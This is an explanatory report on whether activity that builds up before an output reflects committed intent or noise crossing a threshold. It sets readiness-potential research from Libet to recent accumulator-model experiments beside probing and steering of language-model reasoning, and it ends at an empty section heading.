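# Activity that builds up before a neural network's output: committed intent or noise crossing a threshold?

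## What is the buildup, and what might it mean?

The readiness potential is a slow change in scalp voltage that precedes a self-initiated movement by a second or more. It is the best-known example of a buildup, which is a gradual rise, before an output, in activity or in a readout that favours that output. The traditional interpretation is that it reflects a decision the brain has already made and is carrying out. A rival interpretation is that it reflects random fluctuation that happens to reach the level that triggers a movement, and that looks like preparation only when someone traces it back from the movement. The same dispute now arises over large language models, the artificial neural networks behind chatbots, because their internal activity can also indicate an answer well before it appears in the text.

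### The readiness potential and Libet's clock

Hans Helmut Kornhuber and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke found the potential in Freiburg in 1964 and published the full study in 1965. Physiologists at the time mostly studied how the brain responds to stimuli, but Kornhuber and Deecke wanted to record what happens before a person moves of their own accord. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage from electrodes on the scalp. A small EEG signal shows up only when many trials are aligned to a common point and averaged, and nothing marks that point in advance of a spontaneous movement. In *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*, Deecke recalls that they stored the EEG on tape together with the muscle's electrical activity, then played the tape backwards from each movement. This method, called back-averaging, aligns many recordings to the moment of output and averages the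 signal before it.

The average showed a negative voltage that began to grow 1.25 to 1.5 seconds before the movement. No such potential appeared before the experimenter flexed the subject's finger by pulling a string, so the potential is specific to active movement. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that subjects had to move abruptly and at irregular intervals, with 15 to 25 seconds between movements. It also describes the classical interpretation, in which a chain of neural events gradually raises the excitability of the motor cortex until the movement takes place.

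The physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know when in that second or so the person becomes aware of wanting to move. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports usable data from five students, each tested in at least six sessions. The students watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, let it complete one turn, and then flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt the urge. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes over the forearm muscle recorded when the movement began. Each series of 40 movements yielded one averaged readiness potential and one mean time for the urge. The table gives the averages, in milliseconds before the muscle became active.

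| Type of series | Number of series | Onset of readiness potential | Reported urge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned ahead | 12 | 1,025 | 233 |
| All movements spontaneous, earlier onset | 20 | 535 | 192 |
| All movements spontaneous, later onset | 5 | 270 | 183 |

The potential therefore led the urge by about 800 milliseconds where there was some planning, by about 350 in most of the spontaneous series, and by only about 90 in the remaining five. To check the clock method, the experimenters also gave the students weak pulses to the skin at unpredictable times and asked when they felt them. The students placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early on average. Correcting for that error moves the urge closer to the movement and increases the potential's lead over it. But nobody can check the reported time of an urge in the same way, and when Deecke tried the task with his own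 students, he found that they could not do it accurately.

Libet and colleagues concluded that "the brain evidently 'decides' to initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate" the act before the person is aware of any decision. Frith and Haggard (2018), in *Volition and the Brain*, explain that this inference rests on the rule that causes precede effects. A wish that arises 200 milliseconds before the movement cannot have started a process that was already under way 550 milliseconds before it. This seems right if the reported times are accurate and a process began at the onset of the readiness potential, but it doesn't show that the brain had decided by then. That conclusion also requires the onset to mark a decision, or at least a real event in the brain on each occasion. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, argue that neither assumption has good support.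 The potential is roughly ten times weaker than the background noise, and experimenters usually need more than 30 trials to see it. It is unknown whether a single trial contains a ramp of the same shape.

The average also includes only stretches of time that ended in a movement. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) points out that a control is missing, as Libet acknowledged, to measure how often the potential forms when no movement follows.

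Libet and colleagues anticipated a version of the noise reading. They wrote that neural activity of random size and timing might have to reach a threshold (the level at which an accumulating quantity triggers an output) before the brain decides, and that the crossing might coincide with the felt urge. They answered that something must still bias the random activity from the onset of the averaged potential onwards, so the objection would at most divide the brain's initiation of the act into two stages. This answer assumes that a rise in the average needs a trigger at its start. Ongoing fluctuations can produce the rise without one if the average includes only those that ended in a movement, and the later noise model of the readiness potential depends on this.

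Deecke raises a different objection, that the subjects made the real decision before the experiment began, when they agreed to the instructions. *The performance of mind* similarly argues that the students had consciously formed the intention to flex a finger long before any single potential started, and that only the exact timing reached awareness late. If so, the buildup in Libet's task relates mainly to when a person moves, rather than whether they will.

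### How a language model arrives at an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each position in the text, a layer gathers information from earlier positions (an operation called attention), transforms the result and adds it to the vector. The vectors at these intermediate stages are the model's activations. From the final vector at the last position the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

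p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens *j*, and the temperature *T* controls how evenly the probability spreads among them. A sampling routine draws one token from this distribution. When *T* is close to zero, it almost always draws the highest-scoring token. The new token joins the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text to produce the next one.

Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they give an answer. Asked whether 221 is prime, a model might write 300 tokens of trial division, arrive at 13 × 17, and then answer "no". Every token feeds into the computation of all later ones, so the reasoning can alter the answer. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of models that decide from visual input, describes a model that reasons first as drawing its decision *d* from p(d | v, p, r),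 where *v* is the visual input, *p* the prompt and *r* the reasoning. If the model decides first and explains afterwards, it draws *d* from p(d | v, p) instead. An error or an unlucky draw in the reasoning can therefore affect the decision only when the reasoning comes first.

A buildup can occur across the layers that process a single token or across the tokens of a response. As the vector for one position moves up through the layers, the coming token may become easier to read from it. This happens afresh for every token the model produces, with no sampling between layers. Across the response in the example, the answer "no" may become easier to read over the course of the 300 tokens, each of which was sampled separately. This buildup over tokens is the closer counterpart to a readiness potential, which unfolds in time, with chances for something to intervene along the way. Sion (2026) warns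 in *Before the Choice* that layers index successive transformations of a representation, and that a profile across layers is not automatically a sweep through time of the kind neuroscientists record.

Researchers look for a buildup in a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations. They collect activations *h* from many runs, label each run with its eventual output, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(w·h + b), a number between 0 and 1, estimates the probability of that output. Then they test the probe on runs that were not used to train it. What a successful probe shows depends on where in the run the activations were taken. *Why2Speak* (2026) distinguishes probes placed before, during and after the chain of thought, and notes that activations taken at the end may simply hold information copied from the reasoning the model has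 just written. A successful probe there is poor evidence that the decision existed earlier.

Steering changes the activation instead of only reading it. The experimenter replaces *h* with h + αv, where *v* is a vector that points towards, say, "prime" and α sets how strongly it is applied, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. A common way to obtain *v* is to subtract the average activation in runs that ended in one answer from the average in runs that ended in the other.

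With these tools, researchers have reported quite different buildups. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases decode a model's choice to call an outside tool before the model had written any reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, the decision could not be decoded any better than from the text alone until the reasoning was ending.

### Four readings

The candidate explanations differ mainly on when commitment occurs. Commitment is the point after which the outcome no longer changes if the process continues undisturbed.

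On the execution reading, commitment comes at or before the start of the buildup, and the buildup carries out the decision. Schurger and colleagues call this the early-decision account of the readiness potential. For a language model, it would mean that "no" was fixed once the model had processed the question about 221, before it wrote the trial division. This reading requires intent in a purely functional sense, meaning an internal state that represents a particular output, persists, and helps produce that output. Intent in this sense implies nothing about awareness.

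On the evidence reading, the buildup is the process of deciding, and commitment comes at the end. An accumulator, a process that adds up inputs over time until the total reaches a threshold, gathers considerations that bear on the task. Some brain signals that precede a response to a stimulus behave as this reading predicts. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* describes a rhythm over the motor cortex whose strength falls gradually before an action, at a rate that scales with reaction time, and is at about the same level each time the person responds. In the model's case, each failed or successful division would shift the balance between "prime" and "not prime", and the reasoning would determine the answer, as it appears to.

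A third possibility is that the prompt sets an initial leaning, without a decision or a sum. A probe can detect this leaning at once, and later steps may reinforce or overturn it. The number 221 looks prime to many people because it is odd and does not end in 5, and a model might also favour "prime" at first, until it tries dividing by 13. A probe trained on many such questions would often predict the final answer from the first token, because leanings are often right, but it would be wrong about 221. People who come to a laboratory with a habit of pressing the right-hand button may have a similar leaning. The instructions that Libet's students accepted also gave them a strong leaning towards moving at some point in the next few seconds.

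The noise reading also assumes an accumulator, but one that can add up noise in place of evidence. Noise is variation that carries no information about the task, such as random neural fluctuation or the random draw of a token. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* explains that in self-paced movements, when there is no good reason to act now rather than a second later, the person moves when fluctuations happen to cross the threshold. Schurger and colleagues classify this as a late-decision account because commitment comes at the crossing. The analogue in a language model would be a reasoning text in which an early random draw, such as "probably" instead of "possibly", tips a balanced case and later tokens continue in the same direction.

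The choice between committed intent and noise thus leaves out two serious options, and the explanations can also be combined. Schurger and colleagues sketch one combination in which the task leads subjects to rehearse the movement from time to time, too weakly to trigger it, and the movement starts when a rehearsal coincides by chance with a favourable fluctuation. A person may also be committed to moving while fluctuations determine when they move, which is roughly Deecke's objection to Libet.

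### Predictable, settled, causal

Much of the disagreement over buildups comes from treating three questions as one: whether the activity predicts the output, whether the output is already settled, and whether the activity helps cause the output.

Aaronson observes that predicting a person's choice with 99 per cent accuracy would mean something very different from predicting it with 51 per cent, and that a prediction made a minute ahead would mean more than one made a tenth of a second ahead. Brain-scanning studies have predicted free choices several seconds ahead, but Schurger and colleagues describe the accuracy as only marginally better than a random guess. Attempts to predict single movements from EEG in real time have done modestly better than chance. A slight bias would be enough to produce these results.

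An accurate forecast of the output doesn't show whether the output is already settled. Suppose that, halfway through the reasoning about 221, a well-calibrated probe gives "not prime" a probability of 0.8. In 100 runs with that reading, about 80 will end in "not prime". The forecast would be the same whether all 100 runs were still open or 80 were already committed to "not prime" and 20 to "prime", with the probe unable to distinguish them. An output can also be settled without the probe detecting it, because a failed probe shows only that this probe didn't work where the experimenters applied it. Sion adds that a recording made before the output may still have been made after commitment.

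Libet's students reported some urges that they let pass without moving, even though nobody had disturbed them. On those occasions the urge did not amount to commitment, and Libet and colleagues thought this left room for a conscious veto in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before movement. A later experiment that Schurger and colleagues cite puts the point of no return at about 200 milliseconds before the movement, well after the readiness potential usually begins.

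Showing that the buildup causes the output also requires separate evidence. Sion insists that information a probe can recover may play no part in the model's choice. For example, a probe trained on questions about primes might learn that multiples of five end in 0 or 5, and predict many answers from a digit that the model did not use. Sion therefore asks for comparisons with what a decoder could work out from the prompt or the observed choice before concluding that the model represents what comes next. To test whether the state contributes to the output, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the output changes, as steering attempts to do. Libet's experiment did not intervene on the readiness potential, and its claim about what initiates a movement rests on the order of events.

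## How can noise alone produce a buildup?

A model from 2012 reproduces the readiness potential without the triggering event that Libet and colleagues assumed at its onset. The model combines noise, a weak constant push and a threshold. Averaging many trials backward from the moment each one crosses the threshold produces the ramp. Sorting accurate forecasts by outcome always produces a similar ramp, for purely mathematical reasons.

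### A leaky accumulator with a threshold

Accumulator models usually describe decisions about a stimulus, such as which way a cloud of dots is drifting. Libet's task gives the subject no such evidence to accumulate. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that the brain still uses the same process, but accumulates internal noise instead of evidence.

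Their model follows a single number, *x*, which represents how close the motor system is to triggering the movement. It starts each trial at zero and changes in small steps:

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | constant push towards moving (the "urgency", or in later papers the "imperative") | 0.11 |
| k | leak, the rate at which *x* drains away | 0.5 per second |
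| Δt | length of one step | 0.001 seconds |
| ξ | a new random draw at every step, from a bell curve centred on zero | varies |
| c | size of the noise | 0.1 |
| threshold | level of *x* that triggers the movement | 0.298 |

The push reflects the demands of the task, since subjects know they are supposed to move at some point. The leak, *kx*, grows with *x*. The two balance where *I* − *kx* = 0, which gives a resting level of *I*/*k* = 0.22. Without noise, *x* would rise 92 per cent of the way to 0.22 in the first five seconds and then level off below the threshold, so the subject would never move.

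In each step, the push adds at most 0.00011 to *x*, while a typical random draw moves it up or down by about 0.003. But random draws partly cancel, so their total spreads out only with the square root of the number of steps. The noise term therefore contains √Δt, which keeps the amount of noise per second the same for any step length. Once *x* has settled near 0.22, the noise keeps it wandering with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The threshold is less than one standard deviation above the resting level, so *x* will reach it before long, but chance determines exactly when.

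Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene identify the threshold crossing with the brain's decision to move now, and they call it a commitment. They use the word a little more loosely than this report does, because they allow that a late veto could still stop the movement.

### How well the model fits

Sixteen people performed Libet's task, with a thumb press as the movement. Two showed no readiness potential, which left 14 for the EEG analysis. The researchers scaled each person's waiting times to that person's mean, then chose the push, the leak and the threshold to match the resulting distribution. Keeping those values, they compared the model's average path to the threshold with the averaged readiness potential. The two curves agreed closely between 3 and 0.15 seconds before the press (r² = 0.96). They excluded the last 150 milliseconds, which they attribute to carrying out the movement.

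The order of the fitting matters because nobody tuned the three parameters to produce the ramp. Nearby values matched the potential less well. As the model predicts, people who waited longer on average also had waiting times that varied more from trial to trial (r = 0.9). The subjects reported an urge to move about 150 milliseconds before the press, roughly when *x* crosses the threshold in the model. If the reports are accurate, the long gap that Libet found between the brain's decision and the urge disappears.

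The same paper includes an experiment called *Libetus interruptus*. In the model, *x* wanders all the time, whether or not a movement follows, so the response to a sudden signal to move should be quick if *x* happens to be high when the signal arrives. The researchers played clicks at unpredictable times while 13 of the subjects did the task, and asked them to press at once whenever they heard one. They then compared the fastest third of each person's responses with the slowest third. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative for the fast responses than for the slow ones (P < 0.005), although the subjects could not have known that a click was coming.

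The researchers also addressed two alternative explanations. A click might have happened to come when someone was already about to move, so subjects said "coincidence" when that happened, and the researchers dropped those trials (about 4 per cent). General readiness might also have grown during each trial, but fast responses were no more common late in a trial than early. The result is good evidence that the slow negative voltage can occur without the person preparing to move at that particular moment. It is weaker evidence that random fluctuation causes the voltage, since anything that left some trials closer to the threshold than others would have the same effect.

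### Why averaging backwards makes a ramp

The path of *x* is autocorrelated, so its value at one moment resembles its values shortly before and after. With the fitted leak, an average of about 61 per cent of any departure from the resting level remains after one second, and 37 per cent after two.

Suppose someone records *x* for many hours with the threshold switched off, then picks out every moment at which it stands at 0.298. These moments are all unusually high. Because of the autocorrelation, *x* was usually also somewhat high one second earlier, and a little high two seconds earlier. Ten seconds earlier it could have been almost anywhere, and those values average out to the resting level. For the moment *s* seconds before the selected one, the average is:

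average x = I/k + (0.298 − I/k) × e^(−ks)

This gives averages of 0.226 five seconds before the selected moment, 0.249 two seconds before, 0.267 one second before, and 0.298 at the moment itself. The curve rises more and more steeply, as the readiness potential often does. But this ramp comes entirely from how the person chose the moments, since *x* had no tendency to rise during the recording. After the selected moments, the average falls in a mirror image of the rise.

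In the experiment, movements determine which stretches of activity are averaged. The trial ends at the first crossing, so the average includes only the rising side. Leaving out paths that had already been above the threshold also lowers the average beforehand and makes its final stretch steeper. Fluctuations that climbed to 0.28 and sank back are left out of the average because they triggered no movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene call this a backward selection bias. They suggest that it also explains why devices that try to detect an intention to move from slow EEG changes have performed poorly, since frequent near misses would cause frequent false alarms.

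The exponential shape also undermines Libet's comparison of times. An exponential curve fades gradually into the past and has no starting point, so the "onset" depends on how small a departure from baseline the experimenter can detect. In their 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues therefore say the onset is physiologically meaningless if the accumulator model is right. Some studies have found a straighter ramp, for which an onset would make more sense, and Schurger and colleagues leave open which shape is basic.

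### Noise with a memory

The 2012 model uses white noise, in which each random draw is independent of the one before. But slow fluctuations dominate the brain's electrical noise, whose power falls with frequency *f* roughly as 1/f^β, where a larger β means slower fluctuations and β = 0 is white noise. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, put this kind of noise into the accumulator. He also considered whether scalp electrodes might pick up the accumulator's input noise instead of its output, the running total *x*.

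The best fit to both the ramp and the waiting times had β = 1.4, close to the 1.34 that he measured in the subjects' own EEG. White noise with its fast components filtered out did worse, because it could match either the ramp or the waiting times but had difficulty matching both at once. The other fitted values were I = 0.1, k = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256, so the resting level I/k is about 0.167, above the threshold. In this version the push would carry *x* across the threshold in a little over two seconds without any noise, so noise affects when the movement happens but isn't needed to produce it.

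Comparing short waits with long ones can help show whether the readiness potential reflects the input or the output, *x*. On trials with short waits, *x* climbs steeply, so one second before crossing the threshold it is further below it than on trials with long waits. If the electrodes record *x*, the early part of the potential should be larger on trials with long waits. If they record the input, it should be larger on trials with short waits, because strong input shortens the wait. The data favoured the input (p < 0.01 for the period from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds before the press).

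Schurger also predicted that after a longer wait, people would report feeling the urge earlier relative to the movement. He assumed that the reported time depends partly on a warning threshold just below the main one, and that a slower climb leaves more time between the two crossings. The correlation had the predicted sign in 13 of 14 subjects, but it was small (r = −0.116 in the pooled data), so waiting time accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the reports. Both tests reused the 2012 recordings, so they make the model more specific but don't show that it holds for new subjects.

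### What a good fit leaves open

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) point out in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* that the push in the fitted model is not zero, though summaries of the model often attribute the movement to noise alone, and the 2012 paper itself describes an accumulator "fed solely with internal physiological noise". When they set the push to zero, lowered the threshold to suit and reran the simulation, noise alone still produced a ramp of the typical shape, but the waiting times no longer resembled those of the subjects.

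Bogler and colleagues also added up each input's contribution up to the crossing, ignoring the leak. The push had contributed 0.7 on average and the noise about zero, because the noise had worked against the crossing in many trials. In more than half of the simulated trials (52.7 per cent), *x* crossed within the first five seconds, while the push was still raising its average level. Those trials don't fit well with the usual description, in which the brain moves close to the threshold and then waits for a random fluctuation to carry it across. Still, the push is the same on every trial, so all the variation in waiting time comes from the noise. In this model, it seems that the push ensures a movement comes fairly soon and the noise determines when.

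A more serious difficulty is that a model with no noise during the trial does about as well. The linear ballistic accumulator sets a random starting level and rate of climb at the beginning of each trial, and *x* then rises in a straight line. If the threshold is 6,000, a trial that starts at 2,000 and climbs by 1 per step crosses it after exactly 4,000 steps. Bogler and colleagues found that this model also produces a long tail of waiting times and, after back-averaging, a good fit to the readiness potential. It even predicts the result of the interruption experiment, because a click sometimes comes when *x* is already near the threshold.

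Commitment comes at the start of the trial in the ballistic model and at the threshold crossing in the 2012 model. The averaged ramp is compatible with both. Researchers infer the 2012 model's fluctuations from its fit to the data; nobody has measured them directly on single trials. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene wrote that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity but that their study did not prove it. Later experiments have sought more direct tests.

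### Sorting a forecast by its outcome

The difficulty applies to any process that ends in yes or no, not just to accumulators. Let F(t) be the probability that the process will end in yes, given everything that has happened up to time *t*. This forecast is accurate if it is well calibrated at every value. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of all runs that end in yes.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and there are 100 runs. Halfway through, the forecast is 0.8 in 50 of them, and 40 of these will end in yes. In the other 50 it is 0.2, and 10 of these will end in yes. The average halfway forecast over the 50 runs that end in yes is (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2)/50 = 0.68, while the average over all 100 runs is still 0.5. The first average is higher because the runs that end in yes include more of the high forecasts, not because anything has pushed the forecast upwards in general.

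The proof for the general case is short. Let *Y* be 1 if a run ends in yes and 0 if it ends in no, and let E stand for the average over all runs. The average forecast over the runs that end in yes is E[F(t)Y]/p. Among runs where the forecast has some value *q*, *Y* averages *q*, because the forecast is accurate. So E[F(t)Y] equals E[F(t)²]. An accurate forecast averages *p* over all runs, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so E[F(t)²] = p² + Var(F(t)). Dividing by *p* gives:

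average of F(t) over runs that end in yes = p + Var(F(t))/p

The same steps give p − Var(F(t))/(1 − p) for the runs that end in no. With *p* at 0.5, the averages are:

| Variance of the forecast | Average over runs ending in yes | Average over runs ending in no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

A variance of 0.25 is the maximum, which the forecast reaches when every run stands at 0 or 1.

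The variance of the forecast never falls. If an accurate forecaster who uses all the information so far could expect the forecast to rise or fall, the forecast should already have moved. The next change must therefore average zero, whatever the present value. This makes the change uncorrelated with the present value, so the variances add: Var(F(t+1)) = Var(F(t)) + Var(change). Because Var(change) cannot be negative, the average forecast over the runs that end in yes can only rise or stay level, although single runs can still go down, even some that end in yes.

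Versions of this result are familiar in statistics and economics. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) shows that new evidence never lowers the expected probability given to the true state. *Posterior Probabilities: Nonmonotonicity* (2022) proves that this expected probability increases with every further observation. Its companion paper, *Posterior Probabilities* (2020), explains the effect with two people. Alice doesn't know whether a state is the true one, so she expects the probability she gives it to stay the same on average. Carroll knows it is the true one, so he expects her probability to go up. An experimenter who sorts old recordings by their outcome is in Carroll's position.

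Three tosses of a fair coin show that different sources can produce the same ramp. Let the outcome be yes if at least two tosses come up heads. The forecast probability of yes starts at 0.5. Over the runs that end in yes, it averages 0.625 after one toss, 0.75 after two and 1 after three, though only chance moves it. If someone instead tossed the three coins an hour ago, covered them, and now uncovers them one at a time, the averages are exactly the same, even though the outcome was settled before the first forecast. They are also the same if three referees read a manuscript and vote on its merits, provided that each vote, as far as the forecaster can tell, is an independent even chance.

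When runs are sorted by outcome, a ramp in an accurate forecast therefore shows how much information about the outcome arrived and when. It does not show whether that information came from deliberation or chance, or whether the outcome was still open while the forecast was rising. For example, suppose a probe's forecast of "not prime" climbs steadily in the runs where a language model ends up saying that 221 is not prime. The climb would look the same whether it came from successful trial division or a lucky choice of word.

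### When the result applies

The readiness potential is a voltage, not a probability, so the formula doesn't give its height. Back-averaging also aligns runs to the moment of the event, while the formula counts time from the start of each run. But both share the important step of selecting recordings by something that happened later.

The probability a probe outputs may be inaccurate. In the example with 100 runs, an overconfident probe might give 0.9 where the correct value is 0.8, and 0.1 where it is 0.2. Its average over the runs that end in yes would then be 0.74, while the formula, applied to the probe's own variance of 0.16, would give 0.82. A mismatch like this indicates that the probe needs recalibrating before anyone interprets its ramp. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive a related check in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. For an accurate forecaster,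 the squared changes in the forecast must add up, on average, to the reduction in uncertainty, where uncertainty is F(1 − F). A forecast that swings back and forth a lot without becoming more certain fails this check.

The guarantee that the average never falls also requires each forecast to use all the information that earlier forecasts used. A probe that reads only the activations at the current token may miss information that was easy to read 50 tokens earlier. Its average over the runs that end in yes can then dip, even if the probe is well calibrated at every token and the outcome was settled all along.

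## What have brains and simulated networks shown?

The averaged readiness potential is compatible with both an early and a late decision, so researchers have looked for evidence beyond the average. Until the last few tenths of a second before a movement, a classifier in the best-controlled experiment could not reliably distinguish brain recordings that led up to the movement from recordings that did not. Simulated networks also produce slow ramps from noise alone. These results are strong evidence against treating the ramp as the sign of a decision, but they don't rule out an early decision that scalp recordings miss.

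### Do trials become more alike before a free movement?

If the brain prepares every free movement in the same way, recordings from single trials should become more alike as the movement approaches. A noise accumulator also predicts some convergence, because every trial must reach the same threshold. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly trials converge before free and instructed movements.

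Their participants watched randomly moving dots and waited for all of them to drift left or right, rather than being told to move whenever they felt an urge. A correct response earned 2 pence, but the wait could last up to 60 seconds and the session ended after an hour. People could press both keys at any time to skip the trial and earn 1 penny, and nothing on the screen told them when to do so. In other blocks they could skip only when a cross in the middle of the screen turned red, at times copied from their own earlier skips. The 22 people in the analysis skipped a little over 100 times in each condition, after an average of 7.3 seconds when they chose the moment and 7.6 seconds when they waited for the cross.

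The usual ramp appeared before free skips and was absent before instructed ones. The spread between trials shrank in both conditions but shrank further before free skips, and the difference was significant for most of the last 1.5 seconds. Part of the shrinking is an artefact, because the researchers set each recording to zero at the moment of the key press, which forces the spread at that moment to be close to zero. But this affected both conditions equally, and the results were consistent when they used the average of the whole recording as the zero point. The two kinds of block did not differ in the period before people responded to the dots, so a general difference in attention or expectation is an unlikely explanation. Activity within single trials also became slightly steadier before free skips and slightly less steady before instructed ones.

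This shows that something distinctive happens in the brain for about a second and a half before a free movement, but not that the brain has already committed to moving. In the instructed blocks, the red cross appeared only about 0.7 seconds before the key press, so for most of that second and a half people had nothing particular to prepare.

The 2012 accumulator could reproduce the result only with an extra assumption. Khalighinejad and colleagues let the size of the noise change steadily during the trial, whereas the original model fixed it at 0.1. They fitted the model to each person's average potential, then tested whether it predicted the spread between trials, which they had not used in the fitting. In the fitted models, the noise fell by 0.03 before free skips and rose by 0.02 before instructed ones. The push and the leak were both lower for free skips. That alone would have made the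 trials less alike, so the falling noise must account for the convergence. The simulated difference between the conditions closely matched the observed difference across participants (r = 0.90). However, the accumulator is an awkward description of the instructed skips, because the red cross triggered them.

A fall in noise before the threshold crossing complicates the noise explanation. In the 2012 model, only the random draws change before the crossing. If the noise does fall beforehand, some process already under way distinguishes this moment from the rest of the wait. Khalighinejad and colleagues accept that this brings the noise model closer to the classical one, though they did not set out to decide between the two.

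It is also unclear whether the process always leads to a movement, since they analysed only recordings that ended in one. They argue that aborted preparations are unlikely, because the brain's beta rhythm (15 to 30 cycles per second) weakened gradually before free skips, and aborted preparations should have caused partial dips at other times. It is doubtful whether their average could reveal such dips. Dips at random times would lower the baseline period as much as the rest and leave the curve flat.

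### What the ramp looks like when nobody moves

Libet's experiment lacked a control condition with comparable trials but no movement. Researchers at Chapman University in California created one with a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each picture, a word on the screen indicated whether the slide would advance automatically or the person should press a button to advance it whenever they liked, after at least about three seconds. The computer drew the duration of the automatic slides from each person's viewing times, so both kinds of trial ended with a new slide after a similar wait, but only one kind involved a movement.

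The researchers analysed EEG from 15 people, who each completed 350 to 1,400 trials. They trained a classifier on half-second segments of the recordings and tested it on trials not used in training. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen movement trial above a randomly chosen automatic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then applied three standard methods for finding an onset to the average potential and the classifier's score. The table gives the results in seconds before the button press.

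| How the onset is defined | Average potential | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Last crossing of the baseline | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Point that includes 90 per cent of the area under the curve | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| First sustained statistical difference from baseline | 0.53 | 0.10 |

By all three methods, the ramp began well before the classifier could detect a coming movement. A few people also made the classifier's average onset earlier than was typical. Across individuals, the median time at which the score rose reliably above chance was 0.02 seconds after the press. The average score reached 0.87 just after the movement, so the classifier worked well once there was a signal to detect. Results were similar for three more people who did a version much closer to Libet's task.

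Some previous experiments had reported much earlier detection, but they compared the moments before a movement with an earlier stretch of the same trial. When the Chapman researchers made this comparison on their own data, the classifier appeared to detect the movement one to two seconds sooner. It also appeared to succeed on simulated noise that contained no preparation. Autocorrelation makes the two stretches differ even when no one is preparing to move.

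This is good evidence that the slow ramp in scalp recordings does not mark a commitment to move, but weaker evidence that no early commitment exists. Participants knew from the first second of each trial whether they would have to press the button. The classifier could detect this difference while the instruction was on the screen and shortly afterwards, with scores that peaked at about 0.65 in individual participants, but it could no longer detect it in the seconds before the press. The intention to press at some point presumably persisted throughout. If the classifier can miss that intention, it could also miss a commitment to press at a particular moment. The researchers allow that an early commitment might exist in the activity of individual neurons. In at least one participant, the classifier succeeded about as early as the ramp began.

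### Interrupting people while they wait

Researchers can also test what the ramp means by interrupting people during it and asking whether they were preparing to move. In some earlier experiments, a ramp preceded the interruptions at which people said they were already preparing. In one of them, though, people had to move at once if they were preparing, so movements they could no longer stop when the interruption came counted as reports of preparation.

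In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they felt like it. On some trials a tone sounded at a random moment, and the students had to hold back the movement and report whether they had been preparing it. A press within 200 milliseconds of the tone counted as a failure to stop. On trials with a tone, the students reported preparation 27 per cent of the time and no preparation 40 per cent of the time, were unsure 9 per cent of the time, and failed to stop 24 per cent of the time.

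The analysis covered the 20 students who showed a readiness potential. A clear ramp preceded the failures to stop, much like the ramp before ordinary movements. But in the last quarter of a second before the tone, the voltage was about the same whether people went on to answer yes or no. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by about 11 to 1. When the researchers counted the failures to stop as "yes" answers, a ramp appeared before those answers, which probably explains the earlier findings. However, the evidence for a difference between "yes" trials and failures to stop was weak (a Bayes factor of only 1.6), so the two aren't perfectly separated.

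Gavenas and colleagues also used the result to compare the accumulator with the ballistic model that Bogler and colleagues proposed as an alternative. They simulated 10,000 trials with each model and tried two ways a person might arrive at an answer. The answer could depend on how high the accumulator stood when the tone sounded, or on whether it rose or fell in the 200 milliseconds afterwards. In the real data, the ramps before "yes" and "no" answers overlapped. The table shows what each combination of model and answering method predicts about these ramps.

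| Model | Answer depends on the level at the tone | Answer depends on the slope after the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulator with white noise | Ramps differ | Ramps overlap |
| Accumulator with slow input noise | Ramps differ | Ramps differ |
| Ballistic model | Ramps differ | Ramps differ |

The white-noise accumulator succeeds because its next movement up or down depends almost entirely on new random draws, unrelated to what came before the tone. The ballistic model fails because its slope stays the same throughout a trial, so a steep slope after the tone means a steep slope before it. A version of the classical account, in which an unconscious decision switches on at a random moment and drives activity to the threshold, also fails because it predicts a difference that grows as the tone approaches.

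The comparison depends heavily on how people arrive at their answers. Some models of confidence in perceptual judgements use brain activity from after the question, though it may seem odd for someone's report of having been preparing to depend on it. The slope rule also predicts different voltages just after the tone for "yes" and "no" answers. Gavenas and colleagues did not see this, perhaps because the brain's response to the sound hid it. If the answers come from activity unrelated to the ramp, all the models fit equally well, including the ballistic and classical ones. The experiment found a hint of such activity in the lower part of the beta rhythm over the motor cortex, which was weaker before "yes" answers (p = 0.004), though the Bayes factor of 0.7 was close to neutral.

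The result also counts against one late-decision model. In 2018 Schurger concluded that the electrodes record the slow noise fed into the accumulator, partly because the potential was larger on trials with short waits. Gavenas and colleagues did not find that difference in their new participants, and the model with slow input noise failed to reproduce the overlap. That model had best fitted the 2012 recordings, but it did worse than the simpler version here.

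### Acting on a favourable wave

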